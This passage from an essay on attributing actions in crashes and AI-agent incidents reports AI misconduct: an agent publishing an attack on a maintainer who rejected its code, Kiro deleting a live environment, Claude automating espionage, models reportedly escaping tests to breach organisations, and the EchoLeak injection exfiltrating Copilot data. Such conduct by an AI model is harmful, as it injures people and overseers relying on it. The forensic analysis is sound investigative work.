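Some fields contain the software's conclusions. In Philadelphia, the driver-monitoring module recorded that the driver was looking through the windshield for the last five seconds, and rated her attentive with high confidence. But its photograph showed her holding a dark object that resembled a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

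In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested what the gaze field meant. They sat a volunteer in another Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The field can therefore establish the general direction of a driver's gaze, but not that the driver was watching the road.

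The timing of a value can also change its meaning. The module recorded the driver overriding both the cruise control and automatic braking in the reading 0.2 seconds after impact, but no earlier reading showed an override. The collision probably threw the driver's foot against the accelerator. If an investigator placed this reading 0.3 seconds too early, the driver would appear to have overridden automatic braking before the crash.

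### Requested and carried out

A system can detect a hazard, request an action and still fail to carry it out. For automatic braking, the Philadelphia records cover each of these steps. The forward camera detected no threat, the module recorded neither a request to slow down nor any braking, and the car's speed did not drop, so an investigator can be confident that the car did not brake.

The record of the collision warning stops at the request, so the timeline entry should be "warning requested, delivery unknown". A log from the instrument panel or a sound recording from inside the car could have shown whether the warning was delivered. Knowing this would not change much in this crash, because a warning in the last 0.2 seconds would have come too late for the driver to respond. If the request had come four seconds before impact, whether she heard the warning would matter a great deal.

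A car may have made no request because of how it was designed. The NTSB says that Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph, while NHTSA gives the limit as 62 mph. Both Fords were going faster than 70 mph, so the disagreement does not affect these crashes. In a crash at 63 mph, an investigator would need Ford to confirm which figure was correct.

### Who changed the mode, and who could read the data

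Even a well-aligned timeline may not show what caused a change. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-attention feed shows BlueCruise switching off 1 minute and 47 seconds before impact and returning to standby a second later. The driver may have pressed a button, or the system may have stopped detecting the lane markings, but this feed doesn't record the cause.

Other entries can sometimes help show whether the system or the driver started a mode change. In San Antonio, the driving-data feed shows two changes from hands-free to hands-required mode, each with an alert telling the driver to hold the wheel. The system probably started these changes, since a driver who had chosen to take the wheel would not usually need the alert. The timeline should label this as an inference.

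A later dispute over a Ford F-150 pickup centered on who switched the system off, and when. To Vima's *Hands Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers but Carmakers Push for More* reports that a passenger told Ford the truck had drifted out of its lane and BlueCruise would not turn off when her husband tried to disable it. Ford later told NHTSA that the truck's data showed the driver had turned off cruise control before hitting a guardrail and had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Both accounts could be partly true if an earlier attempt had failed. To find out, an investigator would need to know when each attempt was made and when the system switched off.

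NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), issued in its investigation of BlueCruise, tells Ford to give the timing of engagement and disengagement over the 30 seconds before each crash. It also asks for separate descriptions of what BlueCruise, the collision-avoidance systems and the driver did. The same division works well for a timeline because it leaves a visible blank when nobody knows which of the three acted.

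In both crashes, investigators depended on Ford for these details. Police could read the airbag modules themselves, but the NTSB writes that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

Investigators can partly check a manufacturer's decoded data against data they have read themselves. In Philadelphia, the police reading of the airbag module gave an impact speed of 72.4 mph, and Ford's decoded BlueCruise data gave 72.3. Both showed no braking and no request for automatic braking. This agreement makes a decoding error or a file mix-up less likely, but it cannot confirm the BlueCruise mode, because the airbag module doesn't record it.

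## Telling a driver's input from a machine's command or a remote operator's

When an airbag module stores "accelerator pedal, 100 percent", it has stored the output of a sensor on the pedal. A foot is the usual cause, but a bunched floor mat or a bottle under the driver's seat can also affect the pedal. Recorded data for steering wheels, brake switches and cockpit levers likewise show where the control was, and the investigator has to work out who or what moved it. The full-throttle reading that the NTSB reported from the Katy crash is therefore better evidence of the pedal's position than of the driver's intent.

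Steering is especially hard to attribute because the driver and the automation turn the same wheel. Many cars with electric power steering have a sensor that can help by measuring the twist, or torque, in a thin metal bar between the steering wheel and the rest of the steering gear. The bar twists slightly when somebody turns the wheel against the resistance of the tires, but hardly at all when the motor steers and nobody is holding the wheel.

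Suppose the wheel turns 10 degrees to the right in four different cars. The wheel angle is identical, but the torque and the system's command point to different explanations:

| Torque at the wheel | System's steering command | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, to the right | None | The driver turned the wheel |
| Almost none | Right | The system turned the wheel |
| Strong, to the left | Right | The system turned the wheel while the driver resisted |
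| Strong, to the right | Left | The driver overrode the system |

Torque on the steering wheel is only indirect evidence that the driver's hands were on it, because a knee, a weight hung on the wheel, or a front tire hitting a curb can also produce torque.

### Five ways to check a control reading

Many accelerator pedals have two position sensors so that the car's computer can detect when one fails. If the sensors agree, a sensor fault is unlikely, but their agreement doesn't show that a foot pressed the pedal, because both measure only the pedal's position. Comparing different physical quantities is more useful. For example, if the pedal reading jumps to 100 percent and the engine or motor doesn't respond, the investigator should look for a fault or for a system that limited the power.

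An investigator can't tell from a record of "brakes applied" alone whether the driver pressed the pedal or an automatic system commanded the braking. If the car also stores the command in a separate field, the investigator can compare the times. If the brakes began to act before the command, and the gap is larger than the timing error, the command cannot have started the braking.

A cabin camera may show a hand on the wheel, though few cover the pedals. A microphone can pick up the click of a switch, a warning chime or speech.

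Pressing a pedal hard during a crash can leave its pattern on the sole of a shoe. Blood or skin cells on an airbag can show who was sitting behind it. These marks date from the crash, so they provide little evidence of what anybody was doing ten seconds earlier.

Investigators test a car of the same model at the scene to find out what it can do there. The car should have the same hardware, settings and software version, because an update can change where a feature works. A trial can rule out an explanation by showing that the car cannot do what the explanation requires. If the feature does work at the scene, the trial shows only that somebody could have used it.

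### The empty driver's seat in Spring, Texas

On April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and burned, killing the owner and a passenger. First responders found nobody in the driver's seat and the owner's body in the back. Police initially said that no one had been driving, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Crash Probe Finds Driver at Wheel, Muting Autopilot Worry*. Many people concluded that Autopilot had been driving the car.

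The police had good evidence of where the owner was after the fire, but much less of where he was when the car hit the tree. The NTSB combined four kinds of evidence to find that out.

The NTSB (2021) reported that home security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat and the passenger getting in beside him. The car then pulled slowly into the road and accelerated out of sight. It left the road after only about 550 feet. If it had gained speed steadily up to its recorded maximum of 67 mph, that distance would have taken about 11 seconds, or somewhat longer given the slow start. To be in the back seat by the time of the crash, the owner would have had to climb there during those seconds, while the car was accelerating hard.

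The fire had destroyed the car's main storage device and damaged the airbag module, but the NTSB's laboratory repaired the event data recorder and extracted its data, Entrepreneur reported. In an October update, the NTSB (2021) said both front seats were occupied when the car crashed. TFLcar's *NTSB Update On Fatal Texas Tesla Crash* adds that both seat belts were fastened, and Bloomberg News reported that the driver had been pressing the accelerator.

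A seat sensor can mistake a heavy bag for a person, so the steering wheel was important evidence. Fire had caused some of its damage, but the NTSB's materials laboratory found that an impact had bent the rim. The agency concluded that the driver had apparently slammed into the front airbag, deforming the wheel, and moved to the back seat after the crash, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). This explains both the position of the body and the bent wheel, which an empty driver's seat would not explain.

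The trials dealt with Autopilot, which needs both cruise control and automatic steering. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* notes that the road had no painted lane lines. Investigators drove an identical car there and could switch on the cruise control but not the automatic steering. This independently confirmed what Tesla had told them, according to the NTSB's findings as quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023). The cruise control would not go faster than 30 mph on that road.

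The speed limit on cruise control doesn't prove that cruise control was off, since a driver can exceed it by pressing the accelerator, as the Key Largo driver did. Data that the car had sent to Tesla gave some evidence that cruise control was off. InsideEVs quotes the NTSB's finding that these data showed no use of Autopilot while the owner had the car, up to the last transmission on the day of the crash, but the quoted finding doesn't establish how close to the crash that transmission came. Even if the driver had switched on cruise control in the last few seconds, it could not have taken the car to 67 mph without his foot on the accelerator.

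The NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, identifies the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, and attributes both to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. BNN Bloomberg reported that his blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit.

### The fuel switches on Air India 171

The NTSB could test its theory about the Spring crash against a bent steering wheel and a road without lines. The crash of Air India Flight 171 has been harder to settle, although a Boeing 787 records far more data than a car. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports that the aircraft crashed 35 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

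Each engine on a 787 has a fuel control switch just below the thrust levers, with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF. A lock holds the switch in place, so a pilot has to lift the switch to move it. A preliminary report published by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau in July 2025 states that both switches went from RUN to CUTOFF just after takeoff, one second apart, and that both engines then lost speed. About 10 seconds after the cutoff, one switch went back to RUN, and the other followed about four seconds later. The engines had begun to restart when the aircraft hit the ground.

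The engines' behavior, which is independent of the switch data, indicates that the fuel supply almost certainly did stop and start again. The engines slowed after the recorded cutoff and began to recover after the recorded return to RUN. But the flight recorder receives an electrical signal from the switches and cannot show whether a person moved them. A pilot could have moved them deliberately or by mistake, or something could have knocked them if the locks were faulty. Some critics of the investigation suggest that an electrical fault both cut off the fuel and produced the signal.

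The one-second gap fits a hand moving one switch and then the other slightly better than it fits a single electrical fault affecting both at once. This is weak evidence, because the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds if the recorder stores times in whole seconds.

On the cockpit voice recorder, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The preliminary report did not identify the speakers, according to Fox Business' *Doomed Air India flight lost engine fuel mid-flight*. It also did not say whether either pilot had moved the switches, according to Outlook Business' *Air India AI-171 Crash Probe Indicates Engine Cutoff*. The question suggests that one pilot noticed the cutoff and thought the other was responsible. He may have seen the other's hand move, or he may have seen the switches or a cockpit display afterward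 and assumed the other had done it. The denial may have been true, a lie or a mistake.

The position of a control in the wreckage is poor evidence of its position in flight unless something else supports it. The AAIB found the thrust levers near idle, but the recorder showed that they had stayed forward, at takeoff power, until impact, so the crash had evidently moved them.

### Competing accounts of the cutoff

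In February 2026, the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, citing unnamed sources in Western aviation agencies, reported that investigators had concluded that the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, deliberately cut off the fuel. ARY News' *Air India flight crash* (2026) repeats the story. The AAIB has not published any such finding.

The Federation of Indian Pilots gives a different account. Chitra reports in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* that the federation ran simulator tests and took them to suggest that the switches stayed in RUN during the first seconds of flight. Engineers quoted in support suspect a system or electrical failure. A simulator can show that a proposed sequence of events does not fit how a healthy 787 behaves, but it cannot show that a particular fault occurred in this aircraft, because it contains only the faults its programmers included.

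A third argument concerns the ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airstream and supplies backup power when the main sources fail. Dawn's *Air India crash report shows pilot confusion over engine switch movement* describes airport video showing the turbine deployed almost immediately after takeoff. AirlineRatings' *The Air India 171 crash one year on* (2026) states that it deployed about 2.5 seconds before the switches moved. If so, the aircraft lost power before the recorded cutoff, and the theory that a pilot caused the loss would be seriously weakened.

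But the claim depends on a difference of 2.5 seconds. If the deployment time comes from the video, someone has to align the camera's clock with the flight recorder's and state the margin of error. The preliminary report says the turbine's pump began supplying hydraulic power about five seconds after the switches moved. On AirlineRatings' timing, the turbine would have been out for about seven seconds by then. Investigators can compare that interval with how long a 787's turbine normally takes to start supplying hydraulic power after it deploys.

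The condition of the locks is easier to check. In 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a bulletin about fuel switches whose locking feature could disengage. The FAA did not consider this an unsafe condition, and Air India told investigators it had not done the suggested inspections, according to Fortune (2025). On July 29, 2026, India's government told parliament that a detailed examination of the fuel switch had found no abnormality, including in its locking parts. The manufacturer was still inspecting the complete thrust control module, which includes the switch, according to Business Today's *Air India AI 171 crash* (2026).

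A sound lock makes it much less likely that an accidental knock moved a switch, especially both switches. It doesn't rule out an electrical fault elsewhere in the module, and it can't identify a pilot or a motive. The public evidence fits movement by hand better than the alternatives, but it isn't strong enough to support a finding against a named person.

The AAIB has more evidence than it has published. Mohanty (2026), in *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, reports that the agency has a transcript of the voice recording and has conducted a "psychological autopsy", an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind. According to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026), the government told the Supreme Court in July that four simulation tests requested by one of the petitioners were complete. On November 18, the government said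 the investigation was in its final stages and asked for another two to three weeks. The AAIB does not appear to have released its final report by early December 2026.

### For and against cockpit video

A camera pointed at the fuel switches would probably have shown whether a hand moved them. Since 2000, the NTSB has asked the FAA to require crash-protected image recorders in airliner cockpits, but the FAA has not done so. After the Air India crash, Willie Walsh, then head of the airlines' trade association IATA, said there was a strong argument for video.

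Cockpit video proved useful in the investigation of the 2014 crash of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spacecraft that broke apart during a test flight after its movable tail unlocked too early. The video showed the copilot moving the unlocking handle, so NTSB investigators did not have to infer from the position of the lock that a person had released it. They could concentrate on why he had done it then, and why the design allowed a single mistake to destroy the craft.

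Pilots' unions object that video would intrude on pilots at work, that employers or prosecutors could use it against them, and that footage of a crew's last moments could leak. They would prefer to improve the data that aircraft already record. Video can also mislead, because a camera that takes only a few frames a second may not show whether a hand near a switch is about to move it or is reaching to put it back.

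Indian law already addresses part of the privacy objection. The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports that the AAIB told the Supreme Court there is an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit voice or image recordings to the public or any outside committee. But a legal ban does not prevent anonymous leaks, which the unions have reason to worry about.

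The same secrecy would limit how much video could increase public trust. Captain Sabharwal's father and a safety group have asked the court for an independent investigation, arguing that nobody can trust the result without independent access to the voice recording. They could make the same argument about video that only the AAIB had seen. The case for cameras is strong for investigators' purposes, but the footage would probably not persuade the families unless a court or an independent expert could also view it in private, which the AAIB believes its rules forbid.

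### The steering stations on the USS *John S. McCain*

A working control can also have no effect, even with a person's hand on it, if control has passed to another station. This happened on the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore on August 21, 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision.

The ship had several stations from which the crew could control the steering and the engines by computer. According to the Navy's and the NTSB's investigations, events went roughly as follows:

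1. One sailor, the helmsman, was handling both steering and speed. The captain decided to give speed control to a second sailor at the next station.
2. While transferring the engine controls, the crew unintentionally transferred the steering as well.
3. The rudder moved to center. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to turn left.
4. The helmsman found that the ship was not responding and reported a loss of steering.
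5. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The second sailor had control of both propellers, but the two throttles were not linked, and the sailor slowed only the left one. This made the ship turn left faster.
6. The crew regained control of the steering from a station at the stern, too late to avoid the tanker.

The steering was working, but the crew thought it had failed because nobody realized which station was in control. The steering system was in a backup mode that let one station take over without the other's agreement, and the NTSB listed this as a contributing factor. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

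If a recorder had stored only the position of the helmsman's wheel and the movement of the rudder, the mismatch between them would have looked like a mechanical fault. An investigator also needs to know which station had control at each moment, who asked for each transfer and whether the other station accepted it. The same applies to any vehicle that people can control from more than one place, including a driverless car with remote operators.

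### Remote staff and the Cruise crash

Driverless cars add remote staff to the possible sources of an input. In fleets where these staff can drive the car as well as respond to its requests for guidance, the investigator has to treat the remote wheel and pedals as another set of controls. The remote driver also sees a slightly delayed image. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car going 25 mph travels 11 feet between the moment the camera captures an image and the moment the driver sees it.

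An unexpected movement after a crash could come from the automated driving system (ADS) or from a remote operator. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

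Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent attributed the movement to the ADS, which had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over without instruction from a remote worker. By contrast, a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, California, stopped and stayed in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions that prompted it to move to the curb.

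Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that Cruise employees met regulators the day after the crash. They planned to play the full video and rely on it rather than mention the dragging themselves. In meetings that included the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA, internet problems probably kept people from seeing the whole video clearly.

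The DMV said Cruise had shown the agency video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. If the connection failed partway through, Cruise could have played footage that the DMV never saw. But the Cruise employees knew about the dragging and could have described it in a sentence. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

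Cruise also omitted the dragging from a written crash report to NHTSA, which a poor connection cannot explain. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and errors of judgment, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

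Anyone who receives crash video should get a copy of the file rather than rely on a screen share, and should check that the video runs until the vehicle's final stop. An early 14-second clip that the Cruise car sent to the company ended before the car dragged the person it had hit. A viewer who had seen only that clip could honestly have said that the car braked, hit someone and stopped.

### A remote worker's "No"

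A remote worker's answer seems to have affected how a driverless car behaved near a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, the bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

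The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The ADS was driving throughout, so a yes-or-no record of the automation would show only "engaged" and miss the person's part in the event. A timeline should list the steps separately: the system stopped, the system sent a question, a person answered "No", and the system drove on. The order suggests that the answer led the car to go but does not prove it, because the ADS might have moved off anyway once the other traffic had passed. To find out, the NTSB would need to know what the system was planning before the answer arrived and how that plan changed.

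The preliminary account also doesn't explain why the worker was wrong. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo car's lanes, but three vehicles had just driven between the bus and the car, and one could have blocked the view in a still image. The worker may also have misread a clear picture or misunderstood the question. "No" could mean that this was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

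Waymo had other problems with school buses. Austin's school district reported at least 19 violations, according to School Bus Fleet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the violations continued. The worker's mistake may explain only the January 12 event, so investigators need to check each of the others for an answer from a remote worker.

### What a remote-assistance log must contain

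To make such a finding, an investigator needs a log of every exchange between the vehicle and the remote staff. It should cover:

- The question: its exact words, the answers the worker could choose from, and what the vehicle would have done without an answer.
- What the worker saw: the actual images or video, with the time the camera captured them and the time they appeared on the screen.
- The delay: how long the images took to arrive, how long the worker took to answer, and how long the answer took to reach the vehicle.
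- The answer: its exact content, who gave it, and any correction.
- What the vehicle then did: the plan before and after the answer, the commands the system issued, and the movement that followed.

Timestamps can change who appears to be at fault. Suppose a car's camera photographs a school bus at 7:55:10, with its lights off and its stop arm folded. The picture reaches the worker at 7:55:12. At 7:55:14 the lights come on and the arm swings out. The worker answers "No" at 7:55:18, and the car drives off a second later. The answer matched the picture, but the picture was out of date. Without the picture and its timestamp, an investigator would blame the worker for a mistake caused by the delay. Delay is a less likely explanation in the real Austin case, because the car had apparently already stopped for the bus before it sent the question.

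The vehicle and the office usually have separate clocks, so the log should give the difference between them. It should also record unanswered questions and dropped connections. When a person approves an AI agent's action, there is the same issue of what they saw before agreeing.

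## Reconstructing what an AI agent did from the records available today

In the earlier example, an office worker's AI agent was removing duplicates from a customer database when 4,000 genuine entries disappeared. The worker denies deleting them, but the agent was using the worker's login, so the database log would show the worker's name either way.

An AI agent has no physical controls, such as a pedal or steering wheel, for an investigator to examine. One worker can also run a dozen copies of the agent at once under the same user name.

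A language model's output is also partly random, so an agent given the same task twice may delete the entries only once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that these models are sensitive to small changes in how an instruction is worded. But nearly everything that goes into and comes out of the model is data, so an investigator who has all of it can run the agent again, which nobody can do with a car crash.

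### From the damage back to the command

An investigator should start with the damage, because the database keeps its log whether or not an agent was involved. Suppose the log shows one command deleting 4,000 entries at 2:32:07 p.m., with a user name, a network address and a connection number. The investigator then lists every agent session that could have used that login at the time. A session is one run of an agent, from the instruction that starts it until it stops. The list should include copies started by other agents and jobs that an agent scheduled earlier, which can run hours after its session has ended.

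The investigator then matches tool calls to the database server's log. If one session's log has a tool call at 2:32:05 with exactly the same command and a result reporting 4,000 deleted entries, that session's agent very probably sent the command. An identifier that appears in both logs is stronger evidence, especially if several copies of the agent were sending nearly identical commands. A tool call with no match in the database server's log may have failed or gone to another database. A deletion with no matching tool call came from something else or from an agent whose log is incomplete.

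Even if the agent didn't send the command, it may have written it, because people copy commands out of chat windows. The investigator should therefore establish separately who wrote the command and who ran it:

| Who wrote it | Who ran it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | A tool call, and a matching entry in the database log |
| Agent | Worker, by pasting it | The command in the agent's reply, but no tool call |
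| Worker | Agent, as instructed | The command in the worker's message, then a tool call |
| Worker | Worker | No trace in the agent's log |

Some computers also record which program started each command, if someone has turned that feature on. That record can show whether a command came from the agent's software or from the terminal where the worker was typing. The terminal's command history is weaker evidence, because a user can edit it or turn it off.

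Next, the investigator recovers the worker's instruction, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), everything the agent read, the model version and the settings. These must be the versions in use at the time. Some agents can edit their own instruction files, so today's file may differ from the one in use at 2:32.

The last step is to find any approvals. The software around the model can pause for a worker's permission before an action. The record should show what the worker saw on the screen, and whether the worker approved this command or had earlier told the agent to stop asking. An approval clicked half a second after a 60-line command appeared is little evidence that the worker read it.

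These records may not last long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of all storage. An investigator should send the preservation demand before working through the steps above.

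### Two disputes at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, never published its internal report on the cause.

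Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

The two accounts are compatible except on the second outage. The Financial Times reports that Kiro issued the deletion, and Amazon explains why the deletion was possible without saying who or what sent the command. Amazon's "not AI" is a judgment about which cause matters most, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* points out that Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription.

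The Decoder reports that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not need a second person's approval. Amazon made such approval mandatory afterward, which The Decoder says fits poorly with blaming the user. That is a fair criticism of Amazon's controls but not evidence of what Kiro did, which the tool calls and the misconfigured role's settings would show.

The other dispute concerns Amazon's retail website, which had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. The Financial Times saw both versions.

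Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user's error spread too far.

By Amazon's own account, an agent gave the bad advice and a person acted on it. This is close to the second row of the table above, and "unrelated to AI" describes it poorly. The deleted phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the deletion could have been an attempt to hide AI's role or the correction of a hasty draft, and the document gives one team's opinion about causes. Records of each change to the website, and of the advice behind it, would be better evidence.

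### Whether anybody told the agent to do it

Sometimes it is fairly clear who carried out an action, and the dispute is about who wanted it. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, rejected it. The agent's blog then carried a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh plots the account's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person was doing everything by hand, but it doesn't rule out a person sending the agent one short instruction in the eight hours before the attack.

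The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they routinely replied in five to ten words. The statement, as quoted by The Shamblog, includes the clause "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is almost certainly missing, since the clauses on either side are denials.

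Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His evidence for the first possibility includes the existing blog, the speed of the research, the round-the-clock activity and a prose style typical of AI. But an operator who had typed "write a post about this maintainer" would have left the same evidence.

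Less evidence distinguishes an undirected attack from a directed one. It consists of the operator's denial, the agent's comment that guidance came only afterward, an apology post, and the absence of further attacks. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator cannot be verified and had reason to play down any involvement. His low odds for a human impostor are well supported, but the split between 75 and 20 percent depends mostly on his judgment of how such an operator would behave.

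He is also unsure who wrote the agent's personality file, which contains lines such as "Don't stand down." Some lines have human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like AI writing. The file also included an invitation for the agent to revise it. A dated edit history would show when each line appeared and might show who added it.

The operator's messages to the agent would be the best evidence of whether it acted on its own. But the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The operator had also switched among models from several companies, so each company would hold only part of the exchange, if it kept any. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) argues that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.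 A firm finding does require the prompt, but the reader goes too far in saying there is no evidence of unsupervised action.

### Measuring the machine's share of an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The report estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work" independently. It bases this estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity.

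The agent often made several requests a second, which is good evidence that nobody typed each one. But an ordinary script can work just as fast, so the pace doesn't show how much the AI decided. Anthropic also argues that the agent read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. This helps to distinguish the agent's activity from a chat with a human hacker, but it doesn't show what percentage of the work the AI did.

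Anthropic does not say what the percentage measures. In one of its two timed examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and people spent 2 to 10 minutes on review. In the other, the agent worked for two to six hours and people spent 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1 to 14 percent of the working time. The estimate of 10 to 20 percent for human effort must include other work, such as choosing targets, or use a measure other than time.

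The human share would look larger if it were measured by counting decisions. People approved the move to active intrusion and the final choice of data to steal, and Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. The company could see only what happened in Claude, and any work the hackers did by hand elsewhere would lower the AI's share of the whole campaign.

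Anthropic's shorter announcement originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which was hundreds of times too high. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The full report had the lower rate.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by The Stack, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. In that quote, he questions Anthropic's motive but doesn't identify an error in the evidence. Live Science reports that some experts doubted the AI was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. An outsider can't settle how autonomous it was without the session records. The published evidence supports a finding that software carried out most of the steps, but not the specific range of 80 to 90 percent.

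### Incidents during the developers' own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed breaches of three organizations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models did so "on their own".

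Identifying the actor should be easier in such cases, because the developer sets the task and runs the agent. The breached organizations also have server logs that can be used to check the developer's account. Whether the models acted "on their own" depends on their instructions for the test and on whether anything in their inputs indicated that a target was outside it.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 20,000 and each took two hours, the work would take 20 people a year. Investigators will therefore have to use AI for some of it, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, where it used Claude to analyze records of Claude's own activity. People should check a sample of the AI's results against the original logs.

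### Sorting the possible causes

Once the records show that an agent did act, an investigator can ask why. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes under three headings, and match each with the data needed to test it:

| Type of cause | Examples | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: how developers trained and built the agent | Flawed training data or methods, a bad system prompt, faulty software around the model | System prompt, logs from the surrounding software, change history |
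| Context: the task and its surroundings | An ambiguous request, excessive permissions, a broken tool, false or malicious text | User's prompts, outside material the agent read, the tools' versions, state and errors |
| Cognitive error: a visible failure in handling the task | Missing an input, misreading it, choosing a bad plan, carrying out a plan wrongly | Reasoning traces, replies and actions |

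Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps help with all three types. "Cognitive" describes the agent's observable behavior and does not imply that it thinks as a person does. The types form a chain in which flaws in the system or its context lead to the error that immediately precedes the harm. In the Amazon case, the outdated wiki page was a contextual cause, and the agent made an error of understanding when it failed to recognize that the page was out of date.

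Even the developer can have trouble finding a system-level cause. After an update in April 2025 made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

Ezell and colleagues also apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether the model had misclassified the instructions as a trusted request, or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces.

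The scheme works well as a checklist. It produces hypotheses but does not rank them, and it assumes that the agent was the actor. Someone who uses it before matching the logs could end up explaining in detail why the agent made an error that a person actually made.

### The agent's own account

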